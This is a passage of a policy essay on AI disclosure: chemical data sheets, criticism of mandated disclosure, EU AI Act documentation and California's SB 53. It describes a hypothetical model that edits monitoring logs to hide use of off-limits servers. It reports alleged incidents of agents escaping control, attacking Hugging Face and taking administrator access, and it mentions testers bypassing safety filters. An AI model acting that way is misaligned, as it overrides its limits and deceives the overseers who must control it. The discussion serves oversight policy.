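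The rules on workplace chemicals are a closer match for AI, because they require companies to pass information down a supply chain. Since 1983, American chemical manufacturers have had to assess the hazards of their products and send data sheets to the employers who buy them. The employers must then inform and train their workers. Regulators had set exposure limits for a few very toxic substances, but writing a standard for each of hundreds of thousands of products was impractical. In a 1992 government survey that Fung and colleagues cite, 30% of employers said they had switched to less hazardous chemicals because of the information they received.

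The same data sheets helped workers much less. Studies found that workers understood about 60% of the contents and often made little use of what they did understand. An employer could order a different solvent, but a worker who learned that a solvent was dangerous could only look for another job or try to persuade the manager to switch, and many found both daunting. In every documented case where training and information changed workers' behaviour, the firm had a union, which may have helped to explain the risks. The survey records only what employers said they did, not whether fewer workers got sick. Still, the result fits the first condition well and suggests that a hospital will often make better use of a developer's warning than its patients will.

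To help someone reduce a risk, information must arrive while they can still act, reach people with the influence to use it, and be accurate. Companies had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they had already made the decision by then, so the notice came too late for workers or their towns to change it. Few people looking for a mortgage consulted the data on banks' lending, but community groups and regulators did. They had the most influence when a bank wanted to merge with another, because it then had to satisfy community lending requirements. Some manufacturers achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it. An AI developer could similarly improve its reported results by choosing easier test cases, and its customers would struggle to notice without an independent check.

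### The objection that nobody reads disclosures

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010) survey research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and conclude that mandatory disclosure regularly fails and that failure is inherent in the method. Lawmakers have to identify the right facts, companies have to present them honestly and clearly, and readers have to find, understand and correctly apply them. A failure at any stage can ruin the result. They add that disclosure can do harm by replacing better regulation. Because it is cheap and offends almost nobody, lawmakers can adopt it and appear to have dealt with the problem.

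Simplifying documents does not remove the difficulty. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book he wrote with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of a new mortgage form from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which tested several designs and produced a form that did well in its trials. But a borrower signing for a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often totaling more than 100 pages, and the bureau's is only one of them. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to common land that every lawmaker uses. Each new disclosure takes up some of that attention, and no agency has the authority to reduce the total number of disclosures.

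This is a strong argument against handing a patient a system card and treating the patient as warned, but a weaker one against informing a hospital, a regulator or the maintainer of a web browser. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize standard disclosures that lawmakers require, particularly those meant to protect inexperienced people dealing with specialists. They say they are not claiming that information never helps people decide. A borrower may take out a mortgage a few times in a lifetime, but a hospital that runs a triage model makes decisions about it every week and can assign someone to read what the developer sends.

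But organisations also have limited attention. A hospital with 40 AI products could receive 40 system cards, plus a notice each time one of the models changes. In the triage example, the developer's warning is worth 9.9 units, so if finding it among the other documents takes 10 units of staff time, the hospital is better off not looking. One short message about missed symptoms, sent to the person who manages the nurses, might therefore do more good than a 200-page report that contains the same sentence.

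Ben-Shahar writes that where reliable experts exist who could read disclosures on everyone else's behalf, they mostly replace mandatory disclosure and don't need it for their work. This is plausible for a consumer magazine, which can buy a toaster and test it, but less so for company accounts. Fung and colleagues found that investors rely on brokers and analysts to interpret the reports that companies must file, and analysts can't work out a company's debts by buying its products. AI models fall somewhere in between. An auditor with access to a triage model can measure how often it misses urgent messages, but can't learn from testing that another hospital reported the same fault last month.

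Another legal scholar, Eric Orts, defends disclosure more generally in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. He accepts many of the warnings in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book but argues that it leaves out successes such as fuel economy figures for cars and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. He also objects that it treats the iTunes terms and conditions, which Apple's lawyers wrote to protect the company, as government-mandated disclosures. Tax returns, which he lists among everyday disclosures that work, are a good example of disclosure to an expert reader with the power to act, rather than to the inexperienced consumers whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry about.

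Orts also points out that having to report something can lead a company to examine itself. Fung and colleagues found some evidence of this when a law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution. Some said the requirement made them pay attention to the total for the first time. An AI developer that had to publish its model's miss rate would at least have to measure it. This benefit comes from the developer's own response and would exist even if no hospital read the figure.

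In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) agrees that people rarely study disclosures and deliberate over them. But he notes that some disclosures work by giving a quick impression, as when a restaurant's grade puts someone off before they have thought about it, and that the book he is reviewing barely covers these. He also argues that frequent failure doesn't justify a presumption against disclosure, which he considers the mirror image of supporters' faith in it. He would rather test which disclosures work. The dispute over the restaurant grades supports him, since it took 16 years for anyone to publish a re-examination of the illness finding.

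Even an effective disclosure can benefit some people more than others. Fung and colleagues note that Congress banned leaded petrol rather than requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children and legislators would not accept some communities remaining more exposed than others. A warning about a triage model raises the same problem if a large hospital hires a second reader and a rural clinic can't afford one. If this disparity is unacceptable, a regulator can require a safeguard everywhere or make the developer fix the model before selling it.

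### Seeing without being able to act

The best-known version of this criticism in the study of algorithms is Ananny and Crawford's (2018) *Seeing without knowing*, which is about power more than attention. It questions the assumption that people who can see how a system works can therefore understand and govern it. The paper lists ten limits to transparency. One is that disclosure achieves little if no institution can make sense of the information and act on it. If a bad practice continues after it is exposed, the public may even become more cynical. One example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency. Another limit is that disclosure can leave individuals with the burden of finding the facts, interpreting them and protecting themselves.

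The American government introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2002, intending each colour to prompt precautions. But according to Fung and colleagues, increases in the alert level left millions of people unsure what to do. They learned that the danger was probably high, but had no clear precaution comparable to hiring a second reader in the triage example.

*Transparent to whom?* argues that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. On this view, a developer's disclosure is useful if a regulator has the staff to read it or a hospital has the authority to change how it uses the model. This view also implies that governments may have to pay for such an audience before they demand more documents. Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people and institutions connected to it, as well as inside it. Much of the information in this argument concerns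 that wider system. A hospital doesn't need to understand a triage model's inner workings to learn that it missed 100 urgent messages out of 1,000, mostly when a relative was writing on the patient's behalf. The hospital can then have a nurse phone those patients.

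## What do deployers and downstream developers need to know about a model?

A hospital considering an AI model to sort patients' messages has to decide whether to use it, which messages to give it, how staff should check its work, and when to switch it off. The facts it needs depend on the job. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model, one to diagnose skin cancer and the other to process returned goods. The hospital needs to know whether the model is less accurate on darker skin, while the retailer needs to know how easily a fraudster can fool it.

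### Four decisions

Whether to use a model depends partly on whether anyone has tested it for the job. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fairly low rate of false summaries may be a small risk for film reviews and a large one for legal contracts. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run, usually don't account for such differences. A high score on medical exam questions is little evidence of how the model handles a message that mentions chest pain in its last line. A hospital needs a list of the uses that the developer tested and those it didn't. An untested use may be safe, but a hospital that knows it is untested can run a pilot before committing.

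Deployers need to know where a model makes its mistakes to decide which tasks to give it, and an overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a model sorts 96% of English messages correctly but only 86% of Spanish ones. If nine-tenths of the test messages are in English, the developer will report an accuracy of 95%. At a hospital where half the patients write in Spanish, the accuracy would be 91%, so the model would make mistakes nearly twice as often as it did in the developer's tests. If the developer reports the two rates separately, the hospital can use the model for English messages and leave the Spanish ones to bilingual staff.

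Staff need to know how the model fails so they can decide how to check its work. If most of the symptoms it misses are in messages written by relatives, a nurse can reread only those messages. The hospital also needs to know the limits of the developer's safeguards. If the developer has tested its filter for dangerous medical advice only in English, the hospital shouldn't rely on it for patients who write in Spanish.

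To decide when to stop using the model, the hospital needs to know the model's normal error rate. Suppose staff check 200 urgent messages in the first month and find that the model missed 12. If the developer had measured a miss rate of 2%, the hospital would expect about 4 misses, and would see 12 or more by chance less than once in 1,000 such months. Either the model has changed or the hospital's patients differ from the developer's test cases, and either is a good reason to pause. Without the developer's figure, the hospital can't tell in the first month whether 12 is normal.

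A new version of the model could cause such a change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with a bank's compliance and software teams, lists model updates among the events that could make a hiring tool's scores inconsistent. Two similar applicants might get different scores because one applied a week later. A deployer that hears about an update in advance can test the new version before switching.

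### What EU law requires developers to pass on

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give downstream developers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its licence, the number of parameters, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the technical means of building the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include any measure of how well the model works.

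The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its template, the *Model Documentation Form*, marks who should receive each item: downstream developers, national authorities or the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Developers who sign the Code send downstream developers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

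| Subject | Goes to downstream developers unasked | Goes only to authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it was adapted from | Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic |
| Design | Architecture in about 20 words; a size range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | Exact number of parameters; reasoning behind the design |
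| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable types of system; hardware and software needed | No further items |
| Data | Type, such as text or images; broad source, such as web crawling; how the developer processed it | Subjects, regions and languages covered; how the developer selected the data; measures against bias and illegal content |
| Training | No items | Main steps and the reasons for them; computing power and energy used |

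A hospital with many Portuguese-speaking patients would want to know which languages a model's training data covers, but it doesn't need to know how much electricity the training took. The maker of a hiring tool would want to know what the developer did about bias. The form reserves the information about languages and bias for authorities.

Punzi and colleagues argue that downstream developers could meet their legal duties better if they received the fuller documentation that authorities can request. This is probably true of the data on languages and bias. For the four decisions above, though, most of the authorities' extra items would help less than a list of error rates. The form has no field for error rates, other test results, known failures or safeguards. Punzi and colleagues say it records known limitations, but the nearest fields are those for uses and types of system, where the developer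 may describe what the model is suitable for instead of what it is unsuitable for. "Translation, data analysis and customer support" would be an acceptable answer, but it wouldn't help a hospital. A separate chapter of the Code covers further documentation duties for developers of the most capable models.

The Code partly makes up for this by letting downstream developers ask for more information. A signatory must supply what they need for a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product, normally within 14 days, although it can still protect its trade secrets. For example, the maker of a medical chatbot could ask how often the model overlooks chest pain. This provision may be the most useful part of the chapter, but it works best for a company that already suspects a particular failure, and the developer can't supply a figure it never measured.

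Signatories must update the documentation when they release a new version of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years. A downstream developer could compare the old and new documentation, but the two may be nearly identical if the model's size, licence and intended uses haven't changed, even when the new version misses different symptoms from the old one.

Some deployers fall outside this arrangement. K Health builds Hartford HealthCare's chatbot, so under the EU rules the model's developer would owe the documentation to K Health, not to the hospital. K Health might not be free to pass everything on, because recipients have to keep confidential information secret. Models with a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers may therefore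 have to rely on whatever Alibaba chooses to publish.

### Which duties apply now

Developers' duty to inform downstream companies has applied since August 2025. But the EU has postponed the rules that would give deployers most of the facts they need. Those rules cover *high-risk* systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 13 requires suppliers of these systems to give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. These instructions are much closer than Annex XII to what a hospital or an employer needs.

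The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU delayed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots. A supplier may give its customers accuracy figures before then, but the Act doesn't yet require it to.

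According to the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply may remain exempt until its maker changes its design significantly. The amendment clarifies who benefits from this grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

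The amendment also specifies in more detail how a supplier must cooperate with a company that turns its AI system into a high-risk one. Under the revised Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this cooperation includes providing information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. A supplier is exempt if it clearly states that its system is not to be made into a high-risk one. A further paragraph requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its foundation model to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide.

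Both provisions belong to the high-risk rules, so they presumably start on the same postponed dates. How much a company can secure in a written agreement will depend on its bargaining power, and a small maker of hiring software has little when dealing with OpenAI or Google. The Act encourages the AI Office to publish model contract terms, which might help smaller companies, but Punzi and colleagues report that the office has not yet done so.

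Deployers already have one general duty, which is to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment weakened this duty, so deployers must still take measures that help staff learn but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

### Evidence that deployers lack information

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often deployers lack information that a developer could have given them. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM write that companies that acquire a foundation model often don't receive details of how its developer built it and evaluated its risks. These companies have to rely on the developer's own documentation and on public benchmarks, and the information they need is at best scattered over several places and at worst unavailable. The researchers know the field, but they offer this judgement as a reason for designing a new method and don't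 give a figure.

Disclosure can also reduce the cost of assessing risks. Some risks come from the model itself, so a company that has assessed them for one use can reuse the results for a second use and assess only the new risks. Similarly, if a developer publishes how often its model invents facts, deployers can start from that figure instead of each paying to measure it.

Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into questions that the maker of a hiring tool should be able to answer, and gave examples of evidence it could collect. One question is which features of a candidate the system uses to predict future performance. With any model, the maker can remove items from a CV and see how the score changes. If the model is open, it can also look inside to examine how much each feature contributed. A maker that uses a closed model depends more on outside tests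 and the developer's documents, but is still legally responsible for showing that the finished product complies.

*Unmitigated* examines whether deployers acknowledge AI risks. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Even in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to a risk, most companies did not mention it.

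These figures are weak evidence that deployers lack information. A bank may know how its chatbot fails and choose not to tell its investors, and a company that mentions a risk may have done nothing about it. But if some of the companies that don't mention AI risks haven't thought about them, that is a problem for the Code's system of requests, which depends on customers asking the right question. It also supports the objection that information may go unused, because a company that doesn't recognise a risk has no one looking for information about it.

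The most detailed evidence comes from a single case, a hiring tool that a municipality was considering. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examined it with an independent auditor in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*. A chatbot interviews the candidates and records their answers. A separate component scores each answer, and the tool adds up the weighted scores to rank the candidates. Because the scoring models see one translated answer at a time and nothing else about the candidate, they have little opportunity to discriminate. The vendor's own tests of the most widely used models found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity.

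However, the vendor sometimes sends interviews to outside human assessors for scoring. These assessors read the whole interview, so they can pick up many more hints about who the candidate is, and the vendor's reassuring results don't apply to them. The recruiters saw each question, answer and score, but not whether a person or a model had produced the score. The vendor already had that information in its system and could have disclosed it with a label beside each score. Recruiters could then have read the human-scored interviews more carefully.

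Recruiters also could not edit the scores. With hundreds of applicants, accepting the ranking is much easier than reading the answers and arguing for a different order. Comparing the vendor's risk assessment with their own findings, the researchers concluded that it overemphasised properties of the models, such as accuracy and fairness measurements, and did not fully address human scoring or recruiters' tendency to defer to the tool. The vendor couldn't have dealt with that tendency alone, because it depends on how many applicants each recruiter handles, which the municipality knows. The municipality was not yet using the tool, and the researchers were trying out their own method of analysis, so the case doesn't show how common such gaps are or whether any candidate was harmed.

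### Why documents do not replace local testing

A figure that the developer did disclose can also mislead a deployer. The best-known example, which predates today's language models, involves Epic, whose software runs the patient records of many American hospitals. Epic sold a model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the hospital measured 0.63.

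AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sepsis patients that a model flags against the share of other patients it flags by mistake, as the alert threshold is lowered. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. By Epic's figures, the model would rank such a pair wrongly about 17% to 24% of the time, but in Michigan it did so 37% of the time.

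At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The hospital could not have worked out these numbers from even a correct AUC alone, because they also depend on where it sets the threshold and how common sepsis is among its patients.

This could have happened even if Epic's figure was honest. An AUC can change with the mix of patients, the definition of sepsis, and whether the test counts scores the model gave after doctors already suspected sepsis. Current products raise the same difficulty. The triage study of ChatGPT Health was independent, but it used written cases instead of one hospital's patients. The vendor's bias tests may have been entirely correct for the scoring models, but the municipality was going to use a process that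 also included human assessors and busy recruiters.

Local testing is limited because most deployers can test only a small number of cases. If a hospital tries a model on 300 urgent messages and the model misses none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. (By the statistical rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.) At that rate, a hospital that handles 50,000 urgent messages a year could miss 500 of them. A developer with many customers can find rarer failures.

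The developer's information can also make a small local test more useful. If patients' relatives write 5% of the messages, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of theirs, too few to reveal much. If the developer has told the hospital that these messages cause problems, the hospital can test 300 of them instead.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) says that each organisation should take on the risk assessments for which it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under this rule, the developer would look for rare failures across all its customers and report them, and the hospital would measure how the model performs on its own patients, with its own nurses reading the results. A small clinic may be unable to run its own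 test, in which case the company that sells it the product is better placed to run the test there.

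## What do regulators need to be told, and what do they do with it?

A regulator can change what every developer has to do, while a hospital that learns about a model's weaknesses can only change how it uses that model. Good information can therefore achieve more in a regulator's hands, but a mistaken rule also does more damage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the regulator's difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so quickly, a government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if it waits. Better evidence would help with both problems, but developers hold much of it.

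Regulators need different facts from the ones a hospital needs. Hartford HealthCare might want to know how often a model misses chest pain. A state deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether the model could help someone carry out a large attack, whether the developer is taking the precautions it promised, and what has already gone wrong. The state also needs to be able to compare this information across companies, since its rules will apply to all of them.

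California's approach is to "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. A working group wrote the report after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, whose first year is an early test of whether a regulator can use what developers tell it.

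### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

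The law is about *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A triage model that harmed one patient in each of 100 hospitals would fall outside this definition.

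| What the developer hands over | Who has to | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Everyone | Always on the company's website; reviewed yearly; major changes published and justified within 30 days |
| A report on each new model's languages, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Everyone | By the time of release |
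| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | Everyone | By the time of release |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| A report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
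| A warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects its weights from theft and uses outside assessors. The state doesn't set the thresholds, but a large developer must follow its own published framework. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that violates its framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff for large developers and a smaller share for a bigger one. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

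A company is liable for breaking its own promises, so it has a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate oversight," for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to have two engineers review every change to the training code. Singer and colleagues therefore list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that California has to get right early.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why.

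The law also protects some employees who report problems. A developer may not punish them for reporting that the company is violating the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

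These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds data centres and sees a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility in this way and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

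### From an incident to a government response

Suppose that on 3 March a developer's engineers discover a problem with an unreleased model that the company uses to write software. The model has been editing the activity logs that a monitoring program reads, to hide its use of servers that are off limits to it. Under SB 53, the following could happen:

1. The company decides whether this is a *critical safety incident*. It is one if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, nobody had designed a test to provoke that behaviour, and the manner of the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The last condition leaves a lot to the company's judgement.
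2. If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has until 18 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.
3. The office must review the report. It may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.
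4. The Attorney General compares the report with the company's published framework. If the framework promised a weekly human check of those logs and nobody made one, the state can sue.

SB 53 does not let any official order the company to switch the model off, though a federal agency might ask to test it and legislators might change the law. If the company decides that the incident doesn't qualify for reporting, the state will hear about it only from an employee or a member of the public. The office has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

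The best-known incident of 2026 bypassed this process. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked the model library Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it is little help if the developer doesn't notice one.

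California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth is the deception in the example above. But the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable (Kate Wolffe, CalMatters, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*). Either way, a developer that wanted to stay silent would have had a good argument for it.

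OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident but apparently not another in the complaint, in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems and no third party was involved. A regulator would want to hear about both, since a model that can take over its developer's systems may also be able to disable the monitoring there.

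The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, the state knew how many incidents there were, but its subpoenas had not yet obtained enough detail for it to work out which safeguards had failed.

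The lawsuit cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and seeks penalties and an order to change OpenAI's practices. Two days after the state filed it, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, recommended safety standards written by the state, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The information led the government to act, but the attack had lasted less than three days, and the Legislature could not take up the bill until January. This kind of reporting is much more useful for preventing the next incident than for stopping the current one.

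### Models that only the company uses

Regulators have some independent sources of information about most risks, such as complaints from hospitals or tests by universities. When a company uses a model only in-house, however, they depend on the company, its employees and anyone the model harms. For example, OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so no customer could have warned regulators about them.

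SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments, and the EU's Code of Practice requires reports on models to describe how the developer uses them, including to develop and oversee other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by summarizing a shallow assessment.

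The paper proposes giving regulators four groups of facts. The first is capability, such as how the internal model differs from the public ones and how it scores on tests of AI research skills. The second is use, including how long the model works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The third is safeguards, including whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors. The fourth is governance, such as which uses are forbidden and who has access.

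Some of these facts would be most useful if companies reported them regularly. Suppose a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of the changes to its training process in one quarter and 30% in the next. An official could ask why the share fell, even though neither figure proves that anything is wrong. The official would also need to know who or what was doing the remaining checks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

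Companies have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. If a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors would learn about its strategy and might speed up their own research. Tiered disclosure would reduce this risk. To limit the cost, the paper also suggests repeating the capability tests at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, though it warns that the best models may soon score too highly on these tests for the results to be informative.

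These disclosures are mainly meant to show how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California's November recommendations go further and would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce such a cap, the state would need to know roughly the facts that the paper lists.

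### Other governments

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks modelled on California's SB 53. New York's version, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Officials learn of incidents sooner under the shorter deadline, but the first report may contain little more than the fact that an incident occurred.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3%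 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

Under its AI Act, the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has the legal means to check what developers tell it, but it has had only a few months to show how it will use them.

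The US has no equivalent federal law. In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that companies were meanwhile starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump. It also mentions press reports that the commission was about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

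A federal law could replace the state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead if that standard is at least as strict. One national standard would save companies from reporting the same incident to several states on different deadlines. But Attorney General Rob Bonta has warned against giving sole authority to Congress, which has been deadlocked over data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

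### Can regulators use what they receive?

The strongest evidence that regulators can use what they are told comes from two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including requests written in code and prompts that defeated the safeguards across the board, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

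Those bodies had technical staff and access to the systems. The Office of Emergency Services receives a summary or, for an incident, a "short and plain statement". Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a secure portal for both. But SB 53 doesn't give the office power to inspect a model, interview engineers or require an outside test. An official who doubted a developer's summary could ask for more information, but the developer could decline.

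Expertise is also scarce, and state agencies have to compete with companies for it. Of three contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, though three people are too few to show a trend. Bonta says his office is building in-house expertise through a new AI oversight programme, which should help it judge whether a company has answered a subpoena properly.

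California's agencies also have limited authority to adapt the rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update them, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the Legislature each year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If officials learned from confidential reports that the most dangerous new models needed less than 10²⁶ operations to train, only the Legislature could extend the law to cover those models.

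Confidentiality makes errors harder to catch. California's public records law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk because the Legislature decided that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption is reasonable for a description of an unrepaired weakness, but it also keeps developers' accounts from outside researchers who could recognize errors in them. Checking those accounts is therefore left almost entirely to an office with few means of doing so.

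### Paperwork, or protection for large companies?

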